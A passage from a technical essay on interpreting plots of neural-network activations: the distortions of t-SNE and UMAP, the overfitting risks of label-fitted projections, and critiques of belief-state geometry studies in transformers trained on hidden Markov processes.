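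The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user sets one perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that value. Perplexity is roughly an effective number of neighbours, so a point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50. The program then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number of points, $n$, to get $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

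On the page, the similarity of two dots $y_i$ and $y_j$ follows a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} .$$

This curve falls off much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances from a higher-dimensional space. For example, 11 points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. The slower curve lets moderately distant points move much farther apart on the page. If we ignore the two normalising sums, the distances correspond as follows.

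| Distance between activations, in units of $\sigma_i$ | Distance on the page with the same similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 55 |

A modest gap in the data can therefore become a wide one in the plot.

The program starts from a tiny random cloud of dots and moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

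$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

This measure penalises drawing close neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant points close together. A pair with the first error, say $p=0.001$ and $q=0.00001$, adds about 0.0046. If the two values are swapped, the pair's own term is about $-0.00005$. The second error is then penalised only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and a larger $q_{ij}$ for this pair leaves less for the others.

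At each step, two dots attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is greater than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if $p_{ij}$ is smaller. Most programs also multiply every $p_{ij}$ by a constant early on, which pulls the dots into tight clusters that can still move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton called this early exaggeration and used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps.

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* tested the method on 6,000 images of handwritten digits and coloured the dots by digit, though t-SNE did not use these labels to place them. The plot separated the ten digits almost perfectly. In a variant that used all 60,000 images to compute the similarities, predicting an image's digit from the nearest dot on the plot gave the wrong answer 5.13% of the time, compared with 5.75% when using the nearest image in the original 784 dimensions.

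### How UMAP does it

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) from topology, but the computation itself is a way of drawing a network. The program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each activation and gives each link a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the program sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If one activation gives a link weight $a$ and the activation at the other end gives it weight $b$, the combined weight is $a+b-ab$, so two weights of 0.5 become 0.75.

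The layout usually starts from eigenvectors computed from the network. The program then pulls linked dots together in proportion to the weights of their links and pushes each dot away from a random sample of others.

Two settings most affect a UMAP plot. The number of neighbours $k$ (`n_neighbors`) sets the scale of the structure it shows. Small values preserve fine detail but tend to break the picture into pieces, while large values show the overall shape and blur the detail. `min_dist` controls how tightly the dots can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic.

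### Axes, sizes and distances

Moving one unit to the right in a PCA plot means adding the same vector to the activation wherever you start, but in a t-SNE or UMAP plot, the corresponding direction in activation space may vary between regions. t-SNE and UMAP score a layout only by the distances between its dots, so rotating the whole plot doesn't change its score, and the axes have no meaning. A researcher therefore can't add the horizontal axis of a UMAP plot to a model's activations, as Lampinen and colleagues did with a difference between group averages.

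The size of a cluster in the plot also doesn't show how spread out its points are in the original data. If all the distances within an isolated cluster were ten times as large, $\sigma_i$ would grow tenfold and the probabilities would stay the same. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they come out about the same size.

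They also placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. In another test, they placed a tight group inside a group 50 times as widely spread, in 50 dimensions. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group appeared as a ring around the inner one. The outer points had no circular order, so a circle in a t-SNE plot may not reflect one in the data.

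Random data can also look structured in a t-SNE plot. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters. At a perplexity of 30, the points were spread evenly, which is a fair picture of the distribution.

t-SNE and UMAP plots usually preserve roughly which activations are near each other. Two dots in the same clump probably come from the same region of activation space, although they may not be each other's closest neighbours.

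### The elephant dispute

The most thorough measurements come from biology, where researchers use these plots to look for cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the listed cells that appear in only one list, was above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. Chari and Pachter also ranked cell types by closeness, and the rankings in the plots correlated with those in the full data at 0.4 or less.

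Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result in their reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but argued that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They instead examined each dot's ten nearest neighbours. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, more than 90% of these neighbours were cells of the same type, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for two-dimensional PCA. Between 15% and 40% were among the cell's true nearest neighbours, compared with less than 5% for the elephant and PCA.

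These findings are compatible. Most of a dot's neighbours in the plot are not its nearest neighbours in the full data, but they do come from the same region, so the plot is accurate enough for spotting groups but not for measuring anything. Lause and colleagues also advise against quantitative analysis of the plotted coordinates and recommend confirming any finding in the full data. The percentages may differ for a language model's activations, but there is no obvious reason why the plot would preserve distances better.

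### One plot, two very different datasets

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase recovers well-separated clusters. The converse is false, so a reader cannot infer from clear clusters in the plot that the data has well-separated clusters.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) traces the problem to a property of the first formula. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the plot don't change.

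Suppose 1,000 activations form two equal clusters, with squared distances of 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. Activations in different clusters are three times as far apart as those in the same cluster, and PC1 explains about 80% of the variance. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44, a difference of only 4%, and PC1 then explains about 4% of the variance. PCA still separates the clusters, but the drop in explained variance shows how much weaker they are. A t-SNE plot looks the same in both cases and has no explained variance to show the difference.

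This property can help t-SNE find clusters beneath independent noise in thousands of dimensions, because such noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. UMAP has a similar property, since it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on real cell data and on a version of the same data with much weaker clusters, the two plots looked alike apart from the positions of the clusters.

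The same property makes both methods unstable when all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by at most 1%. Depending on the change, t-SNE produced very different plots, some with distinct clusters, even though differences this small would rarely matter otherwise. The researchers chose these changes deliberately, and ordinary noise would rarely be structured this way.

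Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but not from the PCA plot. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cluster are about $\sqrt{4000}\approx 63$ apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre of its cluster, and not much farther from the overall mean. The new point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Someone who wants to mark the average activation on a t-SNE plot can avoid this problem by adding it after computing the layout.

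Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show one point very far from all the others, however extreme it is in the data, so t-SNE plots are poor for finding a few unusual activations. They also tested t-SNE on 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by a vector from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 1,100 outliers left the clusters in the plot intact, but adding 220 central points like the one above halved a standard score of cluster separation.

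### Layouts that score well and look bad

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found datasets with clear clusters where t-SNE plots that scored better on the method's objective showed the clusters less clearly, so stopping the optimization too soon doesn't explain every bad plot.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives an extreme case. If more than three points are all equally far apart, all the $p_{ij}$ are equal. The $q_{ij}$ can match them only if all distances on the page are equal too. In a plane, that requires every dot to lie on the same spot, so this useless plot gets a perfect score. Li and Mossel also prove that, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best layout puts nearly all the dots in a tiny ball.

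This seems to contradict the proofs that t-SNE finds clusters, but Li and Mossel point out that those proofs concern the layout just after early exaggeration. Their own proof concerns the layout with the best possible score, which the program may never reach. Clusters may also remain visible inside the tiny ball, which their numerical examples mostly support. Plotting software enlarges the ball to fill the page, so a reader would not notice the collapse.

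t-SNE and UMAP can also break continuous data into separate pieces. In *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) study t-SNE's score as the number of points grows. When both the data and the plot have one dimension, one smooth layout has the best score, but infinitely many layouts with breaks score equally well. When the data have more dimensions than the plot, the limiting problem has no best layout. In practice, Chari and Pachter found that UMAP sometimes cut a rolled-up sheet of points into separate islands. If activations coloured by date form three islands in a t-SNE or UMAP plot, they may still lie along an unbroken curve in the full space.

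Better software will not remove every error. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* that, whatever the method, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours far apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points for typical neighbour networks.

### The spacing fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to find something that a PCA plot had missed. They studied a small transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. Their plots show susceptibilities instead of activations. The susceptibility of head $C$ for a token $y$ that follows the text $x$ is

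$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right),$$

where the covariance is over small random changes to the model's weights. $\phi_C$ is the increase in the model's overall loss (its average prediction error) when only head $C$ changes, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and $L$ is the overall loss. A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the model overall tend to harm this prediction especially, which suggests that the head helps to make it. Each token thus becomes a list of 16 numbers. Two tokens can be close together in this space and have very different activations.

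Wang and colleagues computed these lists for 260,000 tokens and coloured the UMAP plot by token type. The dots formed a long, thin body with coloured stripes and a protruding fin. The fin consisted of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens. On average, tokens farther out along the fin followed more spacing tokens. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned to count spacing tokens, though they have not worked out how.

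PC1 explained 95.2% of the variance, PC2 2.6% and PC3 0.6%. In a plot of these three components, the fin was not visible, and its tokens formed a dense clump inside the body. The information that distinguishes them seems to lie in PC4 and later components, which each explain 0.33% or less.

UMAP can show such small differences because there are so many points. If the PC1 scores are roughly normal, a typical token has about 2,000 others within a hundredth of a standard deviation of it on PC1. UMAP used only the 45 nearest neighbours, so which tokens these were depended largely on the other 15 directions. But many researchers first reduce their data to 30 or 50 principal components, and the plot can't show a property that lies outside those components.

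Ning and colleagues preferred UMAP to t-SNE because they considered it better at preserving global relationships. Wang and colleagues chose UMAP for its speed and its accuracy about local structure, and acknowledge that it distorts global structure and density. They argue that this distortion doesn't undermine their findings, which depend on which points are near each other. This is a good argument that the fin exists. They also computed the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens without UMAP, and found that these changed with the number of spacing tokens that came before. The fin also appeared in three other models trained from different random starts.

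The argument is weaker for how the fin develops, because t-SNE and UMAP can attach or detach groups of points arbitrarily. At training step 9,000 the fin's tokens formed a separate island, which had rejoined the body by step 17,500. The island stayed separate when the researchers raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125, but in two of the four models the fin never split off.

The comparison with PCA could also have been more thorough. Sixteen components make only 120 pairs, so one could plot them all. Regressing the number of preceding spacing tokens on the 16 susceptibilities would show directly whether a linear combination of them predicts the count.

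### Checking a t-SNE or UMAP plot

The easiest check is to repeat the plot with other random seeds and settings. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a knotted loop at a perplexity of 2. Two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places, while all five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave the same result. However, repeating the plot does not reveal distortions that occur in every run, such as two clusters of very different spread appearing the same size. Choosing the run in which the colours separate best is also a search, like picking the best of 200 PCA plots.

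Another check is to calculate what share of each dot's ten nearest neighbours in the plot are also among its ten nearest in the full space. With 1,000 points, chance would give about 1%. Colouring the dots by their individual scores can reveal badly distorted regions that an average can hide. Xia, Lee and Li (2024) offer scDEED, a statistical method for detecting dubious plots and choosing settings. A high score does not show that the distances between clusters are accurate.

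To see what t-SNE or UMAP does to data without clusters, one can draw random points from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations and plot them with the same settings. If these points form similar islands, the islands in the real plot are not evidence of groups. If they don't, the activations differ from a Gaussian in some way, but they could still lie on a continuous curve that the method has split into pieces.

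Shuffling the colours, as in a line-up test, does not help here, because it leaves the islands where they are. Projecting a second dataset onto the first one's axes, as Marks and Tegmark did, does not help either. UMAP can place new points in an existing plot, but when Chari and Pachter did this with uniformly random points, the points took on a structure like that of the original cells.

The most direct way to check clusters seen in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is to look for them in the full activation space. Common software for cell data gives the clustering program and the layout program the same neighbour network, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the clusters are real. A clustering method that works directly from the activations is better, such as one that assigns each activation to the nearest of several centres. If the groups have known labels, a linear probe tested on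 held-out data is simpler still. A failure to find the clusters is harder to interpret than a success, because noise in thousands of dimensions can hide real clusters from a method that relies on raw distances.

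## What changes when the labels are used to choose the projection?

A linear regression from activations to a property produces a probe and a picture at the same time. Suppose each input comes with two known numbers $b_i$, such as the latitude and longitude of a city it names. The regression looks for a matrix $W$ with two rows and an offset $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c)\rVert^2 ,$$

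where $a_i$ is the activation for input $i$. As a probe, the result is judged by how close its predictions come to the true values. As a picture, it places a dot at $Wa_i + c$ for each activation.

A projection chosen using the labels can reveal properties that PCA misses, such as the hard feature in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues. A regression can stretch a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance across the whole plot. But the resulting plot needs stricter tests than a PCA plot, because the labels were used to position the dots. A good fit will put the colours in order, so colouring the dots by the same labels adds no evidence.

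### Fifty activations that spell a word

With enough dimensions, the fit is always perfect. Each coordinate on the page has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, namely $d$ weights $w$ and one offset $c$, and $n$ activations give $n$ equations of the form

$$w^\top a_i + c = b_i .$$

Points are in general position if these equations are independent. A solution then exists for any values of $b_i$ if $n \le d+1$. In a plane, for example, a linear map with an offset can turn any triangle into any other triangle, but it can't usually send four points to four chosen places. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 4,097 points.

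Someone with 50 activations of 4,096 numbers each can therefore draw 50 dots that spell HELLO, assign the activations to the dots in any order, and find a projection that puts every activation exactly on its dot. The 63 tumours with 2,308 gene measurements each could likewise be divided into any four groups, and some plane would separate those groups perfectly.

New activations plotted with the same projection do not spell the word. If the activations are independent random vectors, a new one is nearly orthogonal to the first 50, so the solution with the smallest weights puts it near the middle of the word. A batch of new activations forms a blob about 11% as wide as the word.

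Adding points beyond the number of dimensions reduces overfitting only gradually. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels. Always guessing the average label gives an $R^2$ of 0, and worse predictions give a negative $R^2$. Even if the labels are unrelated to the activations, a regression fitted to $n > d+1$ points has an average $R^2$ of $d/(n-1)$ on those points. For normally distributed activations, the typical results are as follows.

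| Activations fitted | Numbers per activation | $R^2$ on the fitted data | $R^2$ on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,096 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 0.82 | −4.5 |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| 17,700 | 64 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

The second row is the most misleading. Its predictions on new data are far worse than guessing the average, even though five thousand examples seem like plenty and 0.82 looks like a strong result.

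### What the usual checks rule out

The first safeguard is to plot only held-out activations and to keep near-copies on the same side of the split. If two sentences differ by one unimportant word and one is in the training set, the other is hardly a new example.

Regularisation limits how much the regression can bend to its training data. Ridge regression, the usual form, adds a penalty of $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the squared error. If $s_k$ is the sum of the squared scores on principal component $k$, ridge multiplies the ordinary regression weight for that component by

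$$\frac{s_k}{s_k+\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 100$, a component with $s_k = 10{,}000$ keeps 99% of its weight and one with $s_k = 10$ keeps 9%. Ridge therefore restores some of PCA's bias toward high-variance directions. Running PCA first and fitting the regression to the leading scores also does this. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Most of what the regression could recover was in the first 64 to 128 of 2,048 components, but harder prediction tasks required more components.

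A third check is to shuffle the labels and fit the projection again. Unlike with PCA, the analyst has to repeat the whole procedure for every shuffle, including any choice of layer or penalty, because all of it depends on the labels.

Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out confounds, as in the pun example. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a harder test called a control task. They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The labels have no linguistic meaning, but a probe can learn them by memorising words because they depend on the input. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both may be reading word identity from the activations and learning which label goes with each word.

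Finally, one can fit the same regression to the activations of an untrained network. Random weights still mix the input and carry it forward. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of neural models of spoken language, notes that researchers have decoded substantial information from untrained recurrent networks. Reservoir computing methods even leave a network random on purpose and train only a readout from it. If a probe works equally well before and after training, its success is weak evidence of what the network learned.

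### Hidden states, beliefs and the simplex

Work on belief states has produced striking label-fitted plots. These experiments use a hidden Markov model (HMM) to generate sequences of tokens. An HMM is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step, with fixed probabilities, it moves to another state or stays in the same one, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens.

For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$. A belief state $\eta$ is a list of probabilities for the hidden states, as computed by an ideal observer who knows these matrices. When a token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

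$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer gave to that token, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version researchers used first, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The observer starts by assigning equal probability to each state, and a few tokens change these probabilities as follows.

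| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

We can draw three probabilities that add up to 1 as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the middle represents complete uncertainty. The triangle is an example of a simplex. Two states give a line segment, four give a tetrahedron, and five give a four-dimensional simplex. If we plot the Mess3 belief for every possible sequence, the points form a fractal, a pattern made up of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

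### The Mess3 fractal

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token of Mess3 would contain this fractal. Their model had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of up to ten tokens. They ran all possible inputs through it, calculated the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear regression from the last layer's activations to the beliefs. They also coloured each dot by its belief, using the three probabilities as the amounts of red, green and blue.

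The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20% of the activations and plotted the other 80%, the fractal still appeared and the error was about the same. Earlier in training, the fractal was blurred. The researchers also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target shape but assigns its points to the wrong sequences. The regression then mapped every activation to roughly the centre of the triangle.

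These checks rule out the HELLO problem. Three tokens and up to ten positions allow 88,572 different contexts, so even 20% of them gives about 17,700 points in 64 dimensions. With that many points, a regression can fit only about 0.4% of the variance of random labels (last row of the first table). The fit should therefore collapse when the labels are shuffled, and overfitting can't produce a result like the one with the real labels.

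Because the split is random, a context in the plot may have a near-copy in the training set. For example, two contexts that differ only in their first token, nine steps back, lead to almost the same belief. A stricter split would hold out every context that ends in certain four-token sequences. I doubt that this would change the picture much with so few dimensions, but it could for a large model.

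### What recent tokens can explain

A more serious problem is that a network that merely remembered recent tokens would also pass the shuffle test, because a belief is a function of the tokens seen so far, and mainly of the last few.

It might even draw a fractal. Suppose a network keeps a running sum $r$ in which old tokens fade,

$$r_t = \zeta\, r_{t-1} + v_{x_t} ,$$

where $\zeta$ is between 0 and 1 and $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_C$ are the corners of a triangle. At each step, the set of possible points shrinks by the factor $\zeta$ and moves to three new places. With $\zeta = 1/2$ the result is the Sierpinski triangle, one of the best-known fractals, although nothing here computes a probability. The evidence in the Mess3 plot is therefore the agreement in detail, and the question is how much of that agreement a simple memory of tokens would give.

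Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) report a relevant baseline in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. They trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. On held-out contexts, a regression recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of about 0.985 from the trained network and about 0.45 from an untrained one. The untrained network presumably does this well because it still passes along the current token and a rough average of the earlier ones. The baseline may be different for a single Mess3 process, but the gap between the two networks makes token memory a poor explanation for the whole match.

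A good enough function of a few recent tokens can come very close to the belief, so a close match to the belief doesn't show that a trained network applies Bayes' rule step by step. Dai and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on another three-state HMM. It attended mostly to recent tokens, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight observations. Extending the window beyond about six observations made little difference to the match.

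They also gave Qwen-3-1.7B sequences from HMMs it had not been trained on. A regression on 243 principal components recovered the correct belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, and the fractal was visible, though noisy. But a prediction based only on the latest token was also easy to decode, even for HMMs where interventions suggested that the model did not use it. Many functions of the same tokens can be decoded at once, so decoding one of them is weak evidence that it is the one the network computes.

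This suggests a control task for belief plots. One could calculate beliefs from the same tokens using an HMM with the wrong settings, and fit the regression to them. The fit will probably be good, because the two sets of beliefs are related. If it is as good as the fit to the correct beliefs, one can't use the plot to tell the two sets apart.

### Beliefs that agree about the next token

Mess3 has another limitation. For the settings above, multiplying out the probabilities gives

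$$P(\text{next token is A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A ,$$

and the same for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, reduced to about 66% of its size. A network that predicts well has to compute those probabilities in some form, so we can't conclude from Mess3 that it keeps track of anything beyond them. The match isn't quite automatic, since a transformer's last linear step produces logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, and in those the fractal is warped. A regression from the model's output scores to the beliefs would show how much this matters.

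In other processes, different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. One example from Shai and colleagues is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next token a 50% chance of being 0. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 gives it the same chance, but also knows that the token after next will be 0. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction and predict the following token less accurately.

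The main test used a process called Random-Random-XOR, or RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. No single layer of the trained transformer gave a good fit, but the regression recovered the arrangement of the 36 beliefs when the activations of all layers were joined into one vector. The distances between pairs of projected beliefs had an $R^2$ of 0.95 with the distances between the true beliefs, and 0.31 with the distances between next-token predictions.

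The comparison favours beliefs because the regression was fitted to them. Whenever the regression succeeds, distances in the picture will follow the distances between beliefs, so the 0.31 largely reflects how the two kinds of distance are related in RRXOR itself. The evidence is the regression's success, which would not have been possible if the activations held only next-token predictions.

Overfitting is also a bigger risk with RRXOR than with Mess3. RRXOR can produce fewer than 1,300 different strings of up to ten bits, and joining four layers of 64 numbers gives 256 dimensions. With random labels, the expected $R^2$ on the fitted data would be at least 0.20. Overfitting of this size can't explain a close match, but it could explain part of the improvement over single layers. The cross-validation and shuffling described above were for Mess3, and the same checks would be more informative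 for RRXOR.

Ray and colleagues' mixture gives firmer evidence. It has six hidden states in total, so beliefs about them vary in five dimensions, while the probabilities of three tokens vary in only two. The $R^2$ of 0.985 was for the full beliefs on held-out contexts. As the theory predicts, the picture shows two cones, one for each process. A context that clearly comes from the first process lies at the wide end of the first cone and at the tip of the second.

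Good prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a linear regression will recover the beliefs, so its success is also a finding. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand to solve RRXOR perfectly, in which no linear map recovers the beliefs.

### A different fractal, found without labels

A regression tests only for the shape chosen as its target. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) instead used PCA on single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The first components showed the expected fractal after the whole layer, but a fractal of a different shape after the attention step and before the MLP.

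The researchers explain it by what attention can do. In a full belief update, the effect of a token depends on what came before. In the table above, the first A raises the belief in state A by 0.517 and a second one by only 0.125. Attention adds up contributions from earlier positions, and in these models each contribution depended on the token at that position and on how far back it was. The best such sum starts from the average belief $\pi$ and adds one correction per token:

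$$\bar r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \zeta^{\,t-s}\, u_{x_s} .$$

Here $u_x$ points towards the corner of the triangle for token $x$. This is the fading token memory described earlier, with the specific rate $\zeta = 1 - 3p$, where $p$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The MLP then bends the result into the shape of the true beliefs.

For one model with $p = 0.15$, the attention weights did fall by a factor of about 0.55 per token. The theory also covers $p > 1/3$, where $\zeta$ is negative and the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head should fail to produce these corrections. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a single head learned an incomplete representation and predicted worse, while two heads together reproduced the alternating pattern. If the model were storing past tokens for no particular purpose,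 we wouldn't expect its attention to follow $\zeta$ this closely.

Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, stresses in a summary that these plots are plain PCA with no supervision, but the paper says that the researchers sometimes rotated the axes slightly to match the theory. Rotating a two-dimensional plot can't create a fractal, though choosing among several components gives more freedom to match the theory. The plots matched the predicted shape closely when each state emitted its own letter 20% to 60% of the time, and less well outside that range. PCA could find the pattern partly because Mess3 sequences contain no other structure.

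### Five processes in one network

Two papers from 2026 tested what happens when several processes share a network. Both combined three Mess3 processes with two others that have three-dimensional states, and encoded each combination of the five outputs as one of 432 tokens. The data doesn't mark a token as having five parts.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of storing the beliefs. A joint belief about all five processes has $3^5 = 243$ entries and varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in only $5 \times 2 = 10$. When the processes are independent, the separate beliefs contain all the information in the joint belief. During training, the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance fell to about 10, whereas the joint belief would need 135. This count uses no labels, so it independently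 supports the regressions that recovered each process's geometry. The researchers conclude that the network represents each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, found more overlap between processes in a similar network. The two non-Mess3 processes were clearest on PC1 and PC2 and on PC3 and PC4. One Mess3 process appeared on PC5 to PC7, another on PC8, PC9 and PC11, and the last on PC9 to PC11. Each of these plots also separated the outputs of at least one other process. Levinson takes this as a sign that the network stores several processes along the same directions.

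That doesn't follow from the plots. Suppose one process varies along the first coordinate and another, independently, along the second, with equal variance. PCA's choice of axes is then arbitrary, as it was with the standardised eight points. If it returns the two diagonals, each component varies with both processes, even though the network represents them along separate coordinates. Two Mess3 processes with similar settings could easily have similar variances. Measuring the angles between the subspaces fitted to each process would be a better test. The networks also differ in size and in the layer examined, so both descriptions may be right.

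Levinson describes the colours as belief states in the text, but as each process's output token in the caption. Separation by output token would show only that the network represents which token it received. Levinson also selected the components that showed each process best. The first 11 components allow 55 pairs and 165 triples, and searching them this way uses the labels, even though PCA itself does not.

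Levinson's method for finding such structures without labels recovered all five processes, with an average held-out $R^2$ of 0.61 and a range from 0.31 to 0.89. He then applied it to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the true hidden states. It found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. For five of these groups, position within the shape predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test.

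With only three random groups, this contrast is weak. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass and five of the 16 passed, all five would be real 29% of the time. The best pair of features would also be a fairer comparison, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, August 2026) comes closer to natural language and has better controls. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction followed a hidden Markov chain arranged in a ring. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. The documents still looked like ordinary text. Because Jerpelea knew the chain and could compute how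 each direction affected the next token, he could also compute the correct belief about the hidden state.

He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents, along with two control models. One control was trained on text without any pushing. The other was trained on text with the same eight directions and the same average time in each state, but the state could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to neighbours. For each model, he fitted a ridge regression to the beliefs on 4,000 documents and tested it on another 1,000.

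The main model reached an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer. The control with random jumps reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and about 52% accuracy, although its training text contained no ring. The control without pushing had a low $R^2$. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the current state's effect on the text, and only the remaining 0.08 of $R^2$ could reflect a learned ring. The two models trained on pushed text also did equally well in the part of each document before the first change of state, where the ring gives no useful information, which supports this interpretation. A control with shuffled labels could not have separated these two sources of success.

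Jerpelea also asked whether the model arranges the eight states themselves in a ring, which is a separate question from whether it tracks beliefs about them. He averaged the activations for each state and ran PCA on the eight averages. In layers 9 to 11, they formed a ring in the right order. But activations just after a change still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbours together and can produce a ring by itself. When he used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the PCA plot.

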